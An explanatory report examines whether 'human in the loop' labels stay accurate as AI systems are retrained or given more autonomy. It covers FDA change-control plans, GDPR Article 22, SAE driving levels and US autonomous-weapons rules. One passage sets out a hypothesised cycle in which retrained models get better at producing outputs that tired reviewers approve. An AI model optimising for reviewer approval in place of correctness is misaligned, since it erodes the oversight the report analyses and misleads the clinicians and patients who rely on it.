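# Does human-in-the-loop classification survive systems that keep learning after deployment?

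## What does a human-in-the-loop label describe, and what can change after deployment?

"Human in the loop" is a label for automated systems in which a person must make or approve each decision before it takes effect. Lawmakers, regulators, companies and armed forces use it, along with two related labels, to classify artificial intelligence (AI) systems by how much a person takes part in their decisions. They usually assign the label once, before the system goes into use. Many AI systems change after that, because they learn from new data, their makers replace parts of them, or their owners give them more freedom to act. After a year of such changes, a label that was accurate on the first day may no longer describe the system well.

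A hospital tool might read a patient's record and recommend a treatment, such as an antibiotic and a dose. If a doctor can accept, change or reject each recommendation, and nothing reaches the patient without the doctor's approval, the human is in the loop. If the tool places orders itself while a doctor watches the pending orders and can cancel any of them, the human is on the loop. If the tool places orders and nobody approves or watches them individually, the human is out of the loop.

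The debate on autonomous weapons uses the same three labels. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) divided robotic weapons into those that use force only on a human command, those that act under an operator who can override them, and those that act without any human input. The US Department of Defense draws similar lines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The department's directive on autonomous weapons classes some "fire and forget" missiles as human-in-the-loop because an operator chose the target, although nobody steers the missile after launch. These definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and very little on how sophisticated the machine is. The label therefore describes the arrangement between a person and a machine, but not how the machine works internally or whether its workings stay the same.

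### One phrase, three traditions

The phrase "human in the loop" is older than the weapons debate. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, a law-journal article by a US Army lawyer, cites a 1965 review of AI for NASA that divided control systems into closed loops without a human and systems that contained one. In engineering, a closed loop is a circuit in which a controller measures the effect of its last action and adjusts the next, as a thermostat does. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point to an early diagram of such a circuit with a person added, in which sensors send readings to the person, who sends instructions back to the machine. They argue that AI decision tools mostly lack this return path. Their criticism applies to the hospital tool, which takes in data from the laboratory and the patient's file and sends the doctor a recommendation, but need not receive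 anything back. The tool and the doctor form a literal loop only if the tool learns from what the doctor does with its advice.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, distinguish three lineages of the human-in-the-loop idea that have since merged. In aviation, the person is there to prevent harm. Pilots hand work to the autopilot but must know what it is doing, and the danger is that they lose track. Slides from the human-factors firm SA Technologies list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 at Strasbourg, where the crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, the pilots had full formal power to intervene but misunderstood what the automation was about to do.

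In the weapons tradition, the person's role is to authorise a consequential act, whereas in machine learning it is to supply feedback that improves the model. The machine-learning sense is the loosest. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) defines human in the loop to include a person who takes part in data collection, model design, training, evaluation or use. On that definition, the hospital tool could count as human-in-the-loop because a nurse labelled training records two years ago, even if nobody looked at its recommendations today.

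A doctor's click on "approve" can do all three jobs at once. It may catch a mistake, it authorises the treatment, and it can become a training example for the next version. The traditions differ on when the label still applies after the system changes. For an aviation engineer, it applies only while the doctor still understands how the tool behaves. For a military lawyer, it applies as long as nothing happens without the doctor's authority, even if the model has changed. A machine-learning researcher would expect the model to change, since the person is there to improve it.

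Even within one tradition, the label depends on where someone draws the loop. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. If the loop includes steering the car or switching the system on and off, the driver is in the loop. If it covers only speed and distance, the driver who monitors the system is on the loop. Similarly, a doctor using the hospital tool is in the loop for choosing a patient's treatment, but there may be nobody in the loop for deciding how much weight the tool gives to kidney function.

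DiNapoli concludes that the Department of Defense should drop the loop vocabulary and ask how far people control the whole process. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, prefer "AI in the loop" where a human is in control and the AI gives support, which fairly describes the hospital tool. Wilson and colleagues also object to such reversals, because they keep the idea of a loop where none exists. These criticisms of the metaphor are persuasive, but the distinction behind it holds up better. An inspector can check whether a treatment can start without a doctor's approval, so a rule can be based on it.

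### Review of outputs and review of updates

A person can check a system's outputs or its updates. Review of outputs means checking what the system recommends or does in a particular case, while review of updates means checking a changed version of the system before anyone uses it. The human-in-the-loop label normally covers only review of outputs. A tool that needs a doctor's signature on every recommendation could therefore keep the label even if it rewrote itself without anyone checking the new version. Conversely, an insulin pump might set doses without anyone watching, using software that engineers spent months testing.

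In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) assign oversight to several layers of an organisation, with some examples from hospitals. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. In systemic oversight, a system designer monitors the tool over many cases for drift (a change over time in the data a system receives, or in how well it performs on that data) and eventually retrains it. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces regulations and contracts, for instance by using patient reports to order retraining. These people have different powers and information. The radiologist sees one scan at a time, and spotting a trend requires aggregate figures.

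Reviewing updates is narrower than systemic oversight. A person can notice drift and order retraining without checking the retrained model, which can be worse for some patients than the one it replaced.

The Congressional Research Service explains that a separate rule in the US weapons directive requires a weapon to go through testing and evaluation again after any change to its operating state, for example through machine learning. The rule covers semi-autonomous weapons, the human-in-the-loop class, as well as autonomous ones, so the new version must be tested even if an operator approves each target.

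Where no such rule exists, even a careful doctor cannot make up for it by watching the tool's recommendations. Suppose the tool gives a wrong recommendation in 2 cases out of 100, and an update raises that to 4. A doctor who sees ten recommendations a week and spots every error would go from finding one about every five weeks to finding one about every two and a half weeks. The doctor would need months to tell that change from bad luck. An analyst who ran both versions on several thousand old cases could see it at once. Writing about AI agents (systems that plan and carry out many steps, often using other software), Mitchell and colleagues argue more generally that AI systems err at rates and in patterns that a review of outputs does not catch.

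### What can change

The model is the trained part of the tool, the set of numbers that turns a patient's record into a recommendation. In a locked system, the model stays fixed until someone releases a new version. A learning system has no such pause. The hospital tool could change in any of these ways:

- Online learning: the tool updates its model automatically from data it meets in use. Doctors keep lowering its doses for frail patients, and within weeks it recommends a lower dose to begin with. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls this continuous learning.
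- Scheduled retraining: every January, the vendor trains the model afresh on the past year's records and installs the result.
- Adaptation to one site: the vendor adjusts the model to each hospital's patients, so that a children's hospital and a veterans' clinic run different models under one product name.
- Fine-tuning: the vendor trains the existing model further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour, for example on two thousand cancer cases so that it copes better with patients on chemotherapy.
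- Replacement of the foundation model: the vendor has built the tool on a large general model from another company. That company retires the model, and the tool's recommendations now come from its successor.
- Changes around the model: the hospital rewrites the tool's standing instructions to favour cheaper drugs, lets it keep a memory of earlier cases, connects it to the pharmacy's stock system, or permits it to place routine orders itself. The model stays as it was.

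Online learning is the only type of model change that doesn't require a release. A locked system can still change in the other ways, so "locked" means that somebody decides when the model changes. A locked tool may therefore still differ a good deal from the one the hospital bought. The FDA makes a similar distinction between automatic and manual updates.

Wilson and colleagues hold that systems that learn interactively from human feedback are nowhere near deployment where the consequences are serious, and that the decision tools now in use run on models trained beforehand. If they are right, a deployed tool usually changes only when a new locked version replaces the old one. The effect on the reviewer may be much the same, only slower. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which a tired reviewer approves quickly, developers count the approval as success, and the next version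 gets better at producing what tired reviewers approve. They present this as a risk and do not measure it in deployed systems. The cycle does not require online learning, since yearly retraining on doctors' approvals would be enough to produce it.

The foundation-model case is still hypothetical for regulated medicine. In September 2026 the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI, which produces text or images, in a regulated way. The FDA had published a discussion paper on such devices the month before. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, a law firm's summary, notes that monitoring after sale may have to cover the underlying foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own. Updates would also be harder to review than those to older software. According to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI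 devices*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the FDA warns that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the customary testing on a representative sample. A tool that picks one of twelve antibiotics is much easier to compare with its predecessor than one that writes a free-text treatment plan.

People who equate a system with its model can easily overlook changes around the model. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) count eight layers in a system, which include the model, retrieved information, memory, external tools and the feedback that becomes new data. They also distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. Giving the hospital tool permission to place orders moves it from recommendation to execution without changing the model. The doctor is then out of the loop,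 or on the loop if someone still watches.

An armed drone's category can depend on more than the machine. The manufacturer Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, able to intervene in a mission that the drone could complete alone. Its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* attributes this restraint to both system design and standard operating procedure. To the extent that the restraint depends on procedure, an armed force could change the drone's category without modifying the drone.

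The data and the reviewers can also change, and both are outside the software. If a resistant strain of bacteria spreads or the laboratory buys a new analyser, the model's advice can get worse even though the model is unchanged. The reviewers change if the senior doctor who knew the tool's weaknesses retires, the hospital doubles the caseload, or the doctors become less skilled at judging cases unaided after years of agreeing with the tool.

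### Three tests

Most of these changes leave the doctor's approval in place, so the label can stay accurate while the tool becomes a different one. The label can also become false with hardly any added risk, as when a hospital lets the tool reorder saline by itself. Whether the classification still holds therefore depends on three tests, and a system can pass one and fail another.

1. Does the label stay true of the system? On a literal reading, the hospital tool passes as long as no treatment starts without a doctor's approval. A stricter reading also requires that the doctor have a real chance to disagree. Human Rights Watch took the stricter view of weapons, and counted some human-on-the-loop designs as effectively out of the loop because the supervision was so limited. The label itself sets no such minimum, which is one of DiNapoli's complaints about it.
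2. Does the label still predict risk? People sort systems by human involvement because they expect a doctor's approval to keep harm down. Suppose a retrained version makes fewer errors, but the errors that remain look plausible and doctors let more of them through. The label is as true as before, and the expectation behind it may have failed.
3. Does anyone have to notice when the label stops being true or stops predicting risk? A pharmacist might happen to see that the tool's doses have crept up since the spring. The test is whether a law, a contract or a hospital rule obliges some particular person to look, and to reconsider the label if the answer is bad.

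## Which rules turn on the degree of human involvement, and when is the category fixed?

Whether anyone has to reconsider a label depends largely on the rule that uses it. In medicine, data protection, driving and weapons, rules attach consequences to how much a person takes part in a decision, though few of them use the words "human in the loop". The EU's AI Act instead classes a system as high-risk mainly because of its purpose, and the duty of human oversight follows from that class.

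### Medical software

In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a scale that categorizes medical software by the seriousness of the patient's condition and the software's role in the decision. Software can inform a decision by laying out options or background, drive it by pointing to the next test or treatment, or make the diagnosis or treatment decision itself, so that action follows more or less immediately. For a critical condition, these roles put the software in category II, III or IV respectively. Each step down in seriousness lowers the category by one, to a minimum of I.

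Suppose the hospital tool recommends antibiotics for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It would probably count as driving treatment, which puts it in category III. It moves to category IV if the vendor starts selling it as a tool that places the orders itself, but stays in category III if the doctors stop reading the recommendations before they approve them.

The maker sets the category by writing a statement of what the software is for, and should revisit the category when a change to the software alters that statement. Retraining on last year's records usually doesn't alter it. The forum cannot enforce this, so the scale matters only as far as national regulators build on it. The FDA adopted a companion document on clinical evaluation as US guidance in 2017 but withdrew it on 7 January 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*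 (2026).

The FDA sorts devices into three risk classes. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports about 1,450 authorised AI-enabled devices, most of them in the middle class. It describes a system in which the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time, expecting it to stay largely the same. A maker that changes a device after sale generally has to file again.

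Some software falls outside these rules altogether. In 2016 Congress removed decision-support software from the legal definition of a device if it meets four conditions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the software must not analyse medical images or certain kinds of signal. It must also display or analyse medical information, and support the decisions of a health professional. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reproduces the wording of the fourth condition, which concerns human involvement. The software must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them.

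The maker of a tool that meets these conditions needs no FDA review before selling it and has no duty as a device maker to report harm. The FDA's rules on changes to devices do not apply either, so the vendor could retrain the tool every January without FDA review. The maker normally decides for itself whether the tool qualifies.

The condition on independent review depends on what the maker intends doctors to do, not on what they actually do. The FDA can look beyond the maker's stated intent and infer it from the tool's design and advertising. A vendor whose tool gave no reasons for its advice would struggle to argue that doctors could review the basis of that advice. But if the tool does give reasons and busy doctors ignore them, their habit does not by itself turn the tool into a device. An update can also weaken the review without changing the maker's intent. For example, if the screen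 still lists the factors that mattered to the previous model, even a conscientious doctor will check the wrong reasons.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on the exemption and replaced a 2022 version on 6 January. According to Covington, critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it added conditions with no basis in the statute. That version expected exempt software to offer a list of options. Under the new version, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

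A tool that names one antibiotic may therefore have left FDA oversight that day, although nobody had changed the tool or how doctors used it. The FDA did not ask for public comment first. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes that were more than minor. It also reports that the FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to promote innovation in AI, although the guidance does not specifically mention AI.

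### Automated decisions about people

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to a test of what people actually do. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

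In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) made it harder for companies to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by putting an employee between the machine and the decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman's loan application after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she wanted to know how SCHUFA had reached her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that its business partners made the actual decisions.

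The court held that the score could itself be the decision. It broke Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. Whether the effect was significant depended on how heavily lenders relied on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the consumer's score was low. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly, even though the bank decided whether to lend.

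The judges also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the applicant's score, and the bank could not explain it because lenders generally do not have that information.

The category therefore depended on how lenders used the score. Commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum on constitutional law, stressed that the score counted as a decision because of the factual finding about how banks used it. That use can change while the software stays the same. Suppose loan officers at first approve a third of the applicants with low scores, and three years later approve one in fifty. The score would then be much more likely to fall under Article 22, even if SCHUFA had not changed its formula or told anyone anything new. The opposite could happen at a bank that trained its staff to examine each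 file more closely.

The judgment has limits as a model for checking human involvement. It sets no threshold for how strongly a lender must rely on a score. The CJEU accepted the German court's finding about the lenders without studying them itself, and the case involved a score that passed from one company to another. The guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities issued in 2018 are more useful for an organisation that runs its own system and has an employee approve the results. They require the employee to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and they treat a token gesture as no involvement.

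An organisation judges for itself whether its decisions fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. Nobody assigns the category in advance, and a regulator or court may later disagree with the organisation. In the SCHUFA case, the applicant complained in October 2018 and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. During the dispute, SCHUFA argued that it had already erased the disputed score. The GDPR does require an impact assessment for many automated systems, and a review when the risk changes, but the organisation has to notice the change. In principle, then, the category can change as soon as practice does, but it may take several years for a court to settle which category applies.

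### Cars

The usual scale for cars is J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International that sorts driving automation into levels 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to step in, so the driver is on the loop. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions and the driver may look away, but must take over when the car asks. A Level 4 car can also bring itself to a safe stop if nobody responds, and a Level 5 car can do the same anywhere a person could drive.

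SAE assigns the levels by design intent, not by measurement. The maker decides what the feature is for and what it expects of the driver. Someone who falls asleep at the wheel of a Level 2 car is misusing it, and the car remains at Level 2. Many of these cars monitor the driver with a camera or steering-wheel sensors and switch the feature off if the driver keeps looking away. Most hospitals and banks don't try to monitor their human reviewers this closely. But the monitoring only enforces the declared level and does not change it. A maker could learn from its own cameras that half its customers were barely watching the road and still describe the feature as Level 2.

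The standard has no legal force of its own, but lawmakers have used it. California requires a permit to test or deploy cars on public roads at Level 3 or above, but not at Level 2. Whether a state regulator examines a system before it goes on public roads can therefore depend on how the maker describes its intentions.

Tesla is the best-known company trying to move cars from supervised to unsupervised driving by software update. Since 2016 it has sold what it now calls Full Self-Driving (Supervised), promising that later software would not need a driver. In December 2020, a Tesla lawyer told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that the final release of its feature for city streets would still be at Level 2. In October 2024, chief executive Elon Musk said Tesla expected to begin unsupervised driving in Texas and California the following year, in its Model 3 and Model Y. By January 2026,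 some of the company's Model Y taxis in Austin were carrying passengers with no employee on board, while Model Y owners still had to supervise their cars. Two cars of the same model could therefore have different levels, depending on their software and on what Tesla intended them to do.

Changing the level in this way is at least visible, and in countries that apply UN Regulation No. 156, including EU members and Japan, it would also trigger a legal check. Before releasing an update, the maker must assess and record whether it affects anything the authorities approved, or adds or enables a function the car did not have at approval. If the approval no longer covers the car, the maker must go back to the authority. An inspector can see which approved version a car carries from an identification number for the regulated software. The United States does not apply the regulation. Makers there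 certify their own cars against federal safety standards, so permission for an unsupervised version depends largely on the states.

Under the UN rule, the maker is the first to review an update. That review would catch a switch from Level 2 to Level 3. It is much less useful when an update makes a Level 2 car drive so smoothly that people stop watching, because the declared functions and the driver's duties have not changed.

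### Weapons

The US Department of Defense has more detailed rules on change than any of these regimes, but they are not based on the loop vocabulary. Before the latest edition of the department's directive on autonomous weapons came out, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the think tank CSIS, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in department policy. Others, including the Congressional Research Service, apply the loop labels to the directive's own classes.

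The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) uses "semi-autonomous" for human-in-the-loop weapons, which are intended to engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its "autonomous" class includes both human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop weapons, because weapons that an operator supervises and can stop still select and engage targets by themselves.

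An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the armed forces receive it. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt if it isn't intended to work autonomously in any mode. Some operator-supervised weapons are exempt too, such as those that defend a manned base or ship against incoming missiles. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing and legal review. The directive also calls for officials to document the reason for an exemption at both stages, so a weapon's category is decided twice.

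Like the medical rules, this classification relies on intent, which is why a drone such as the Altius can count as semi-autonomous although it could complete a mission alone. A weapon's category can also be hard to determine from outside, as with the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that Just Security also discusses. Its manufacturer says that a human operator fully performs its precision strikes. A 2021 UN report described its possible use in Libya against retreating forces without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes.

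A weapon can also change category during a single mission, even if its software stays the same. In an example from Just Security, an operator sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones search the area for tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the operator selected.

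Several kinds of change trigger the senior review. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. A semi-autonomous weapon needs one if somebody modifies it to work autonomously, unless it then fits another exemption. Commanders in the field must also ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that breaks the terms of its exemption without specific approval. Unlike the medical exemption and the SAE levels, this duty covers what people do with the weapon.

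The separate duty to retest applies to every class. After a weapon's first operational tests, any further change must be tested appropriately to make sure that critical safety features have not got worse. The tests must also identify any new "operating states". The Pentagon's director of operational testing can require additional tests for each new or revised state.

The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of a change in operating state, but machine learning does not appear in the directive's provisions on retesting. The directive defines an operating state only as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". A targeting model could learn to recognise tanks differently while the weapon kept the same states, such as searching, tracking and firing. The broader duty to test any further change would still apply, so the Service seems right that such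 learning requires retesting, even if operating states are a weak basis for that conclusion. The directive clearly allows for models to change, because it also requires tests of whether a weapon's algorithms can be reprogrammed quickly on new data.

It is less clear how the rule would work for a weapon that learned continuously, because the rule calls for testing new versions and such a weapon may not have distinct ones. If a drone adjusted its model after every flight, the department would have to test it between flights, agree in advance on how far the model could change, or switch the learning off. The 2023 text does not specify which.

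The directive requires different monitoring for different classes of weapon. Before fielding a weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that someone will monitor changes in its environment, data inputs and use. For weapons in general, it requires monitoring only of changes in design and environment. The human-in-the-loop class depends most on an operator's choice of each target, yet the directive has no equivalent requirement to monitor whether that choice has become a formality. It does require the armed services to train operators and periodically review that training, which is some protection.

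On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls this the first fixed revision cycle in the directive's history. Reviewing the definitions every year would keep the classes up to date with technology, but it would not check whether each weapon is still in the right class.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked what would offset the danger if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Retesting would be an obvious step to shorten, since it recurs with every update.

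Existing rules let the deputy defence secretary waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, though the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress must now be notified of any waiver. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog reported that the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

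A supplier's contract can also keep a system in its category. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive action against it (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The Pentagon had decided in January that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. If it succeeds in imposing this requirement, the user alone will decide how much human involvement remains, within the law and the directive.

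### Declared roles and actual use

| Category | What follows from it | Who assigns it, and when | What reopens it | Does it depend on what people do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators' forum scale: inform, drive, or diagnose and treat | A risk category that national regulators may use | The maker, when it states the software's purpose | A change to that statement | No |
| US decision-support exemption | Freedom from FDA device rules | The maker, usually before sale; the FDA can disagree | A change in intended use, or in the FDA's guidance | Only as evidence of the maker's intent |
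| GDPR Article 22: "solely" automated | A ban with exceptions, and rights to an explanation and human intervention | The organisation at first; a regulator or court if someone complains | A complaint, an investigation or a change in risk | Yes |
| SAE driving levels | Permits and other duties, where lawmakers have adopted the levels | The maker, for each feature | A new design intent; UN rules separately check updates | No |
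| Directive 3000.09 classes | Senior review, or exemption from it | Defence officials, before development and before fielding | A substantial change to an approved weapon, or use outside an exemption | Partly, through commanders' duties |

Legal classification mostly depends on declared roles, though these are not always fixed permanently on one date. Makers declare the roles for medical software and cars, and defence officials declare them for weapons. Only Article 22 depends mainly on how people use the output, though the weapons directive partly does too.

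The category can change after it is first set. The weapons rules have two review dates and a list of changes that require a third review. A product's place on the medical scale or its driving level changes when the maker gives it a new role, and Article 22 has no fixed date. The bigger problem is what counts as a reason for another review. Outside data protection, it is nearly always a change to the machine, its stated purpose or the place where people use it. If doctors gradually stop reading what they approve, that usually wouldn't lead to a review.

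There are still good reasons to rely on declared roles. A maker has to know which rules apply before it sells anything, and it cannot supervise every ward that uses its product. If the category depended on how people used the tool in practice, the same tool might be exempt in a hospital where staff check its output carefully and regulated in one where they are too rushed to do so. SCHUFA had to answer for the habits of banks, which it did not control, although only SCHUFA could explain the score.

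It is also hard to tell how carefully people review recommendations in practice. A doctor who accepts 98 of every 100 may be approving them without thought, or may be checking each one and finding that the tool is usually right. The German court's finding about loan refusals is similarly ambiguous, since careful bank staff might have turned down most of those applicants anyway. This ambiguity did not matter for Article 22, where the score's influence on the outcome was enough, but it matters a great deal for a rule that relies on the reviewer to catch mistakes. The acceptance rate doesn't show whether the doctor catches them, so someone would have to count how many of the tool's wrong recommendations the doctor stopped.

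## How can a medical device keep changing under FDA rules?

Suppose the hospital's antibiotic tool does not qualify for the decision-support exemption, so the FDA regulates it as a medical device. The vendor wants to retrain it every January on the past year's records. Each time, the vendor must decide whether the new version needs a new application to the FDA. Most devices need one if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use (what the maker says the device is for). The rule for the highest-risk devices is stricter and generally covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

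Retraining will often meet these conditions, since it is meant to make the tool more effective. The vendor could file every year or leave an ageing model in place.

US law now also lets a maker list in its application the changes it expects to make and explain how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises this predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with the device, the maker then reviews each update itself and can make the listed changes without filing again.

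### From discussion paper to law

As the Congressional Research Service explains, the FDA proposed these plans in a 2019 discussion paper on medical software that uses AI, to help reduce repeated filings. Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a change that is consistent with an authorised plan needs no new application. The plan must keep the device within its intended use. If the FDA cleared the device because it was substantially equivalent to an earlier one (its predicate), the device must also remain substantially equivalent to that predicate. Section 515C covers devices with or without AI.

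The FDA's detailed advice for AI is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), issued that December after a draft in April 2023. Because it is guidance, a maker may propose another way to meet the law. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found that the final version differed little from the draft, except that it covered AI in general and not only machine learning. At a webinar on the guidance, transcribed in the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), staff said commenters had asked for more types of change. The FDA could not relax the limit on intended use, because the statute sets it, but it allowed some changes to the "indications for use", a more detailed statement of the conditions and patients that a device is for. For example, a plan may add another compatible device to that statement.

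The FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, apparently with small changes. The FDA Group (2025), a private firm, reported in the trade newsletter *RA/QA News Roll* that the agency had removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy. The 2024 text took its definitions of AI and machine learning from a 2023 executive order and endorsed the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. It also referred makers to the Blueprint for further patient characteristics to consider when collecting data, such as disability and national origin. If the FDA deleted that reference without replacing it, makers lost a prompt to check more groups of patients.

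The procedure seems to be the same as in December 2024. The FDA's summary of the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lists the same contents for a plan. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) describes the same decision flowchart, labelling advice and enforcement rules.

Other countries have taken up similar ideas. In 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator published joint principles for such plans. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that these principles call for makers to define anticipated changes clearly and verifiably. Health Canada has since accepted plans in licence applications. Japan amended its law in 2019 so that a maker can get a plan of changes approved in advance and then notify the regulator of each change instead of applying again. The EU's AI Act also has an exception for planned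 changes, but within a different system of assessment.

### What a plan contains

A plan has three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment.

In the description of modifications, the maker lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance expected afterwards. The FDA advises makers to keep the list short and specific. Changes it considers generally suitable include retraining the model on new data of the same type to improve its performance, adding inputs such as images from another make of scanner, and tailoring the device to a subgroup of the population it already covers. The antibiotic vendor could list "yearly retraining on records from the same kinds of patients, to raise the share of infections for which the tool picks an effective drug", but not "improvement through experience", because nobody could design a test for that.

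In the modification protocol, the maker explains how it will collect data for each change, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. Retraining may alter a neural network's structure, such as its number of layers, if the maker justifies this in advance. The test cases must stay hidden from the people who develop the model, and should generally come from different hospitals than the training cases. The maker also explains how it will establish the reference standard, the FDA's term for the right answer to each test case. For the antibiotic tool, this could be the judgement of infection specialists who see the laboratory results but not the tool's advice.

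The maker sets the pass marks in advance and compares each new version with the original device and the current one. If a new version fails, the maker must record the failure and keep the change out of the device. The maker may test again only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. The protocol also covers what happens after release, including how the maker will inform users and monitor harm. The FDA suggests that makers consider whether they will need a way to return devices to an earlier version.

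In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, both individually and together. Suppose the antibiotic vendor plans to retrain its model every year and also to accept results from a new laboratory analyser. Each change could be safe alone, but a model retrained mostly on the old analyser's results might make errors on the new one's. The maker also has to link every listed change to the methods for testing it, and the FDA recommends doing this in a table.

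The FDA also recommends that the labelling tell users about the plan and warn them that updates may change the device's performance, inputs or use. The maker should describe each update in the labelling when it takes effect, not earlier, because describing it earlier would mislead users about the version they have.

### One update, step by step

Suppose the FDA has authorised the antibiotic tool with a plan for yearly retraining. In January, the vendor has a new version ready and works through these steps:

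1. It checks whether the change is in the description of modifications. Retraining on the past year's records is. A new module that recommends antiviral drugs is not.
2. It checks whether it followed the protocol and whether the new version met the pass marks.
3. If the change passes both checks, the vendor releases the new version, updates the labelling, informs the hospitals and keeps the evidence in its own records. It does not apply to the FDA.

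A change that fails one of these checks does not always need a new application. As with any device, a change outside the plan may be too minor to require one, though the antiviral module almost certainly would. The FDA is stricter about a change that is listed in the plan but departs from its protocol. The maker will probably have to file an application for it, because a plan contains only changes that would normally need one.

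The FDA illustrates this with software that recommends ventilator settings. The maker retrains the model for patients with a particular condition, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. Because of that change, the maker needs a new application.

If a maker departs from an authorised plan, its device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the statute, and the FDA can seek to seize it or obtain a court order against its sale. The maker may, however, skip a planned change or file an ordinary application for it.

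When an update passes its tests, only people working for the maker or on its behalf review it before release. Federal rules require companies to review, approve and document design changes, but the FDA does not see the test results before the update reaches patients. If the maker later files for a different change to the device, it should summarise the updates it has made under the plan, but the FDA does not intend to reassess whether those updates were adequate. The quality of the review therefore depends heavily on the pass marks the FDA agreed to at the start and on the maker's honesty in applying them.

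Under Section 515C, a competitor that seeks clearance for a similar device must compare it with the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. The updated version can serve as the comparison device, or predicate, only after the FDA clears it in a later application. Changing the plan itself normally requires an application too.

### Fewer false alarms, with a limit on missed patients

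The FDA's guidance describes a hypothetical patient monitor for intensive care. Its software reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects the onset of dangerous instability. The maker's plan lets the company retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity, the share of real episodes that set off the alarm, stays within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's. This margin is the largest loss of performance the test allows.

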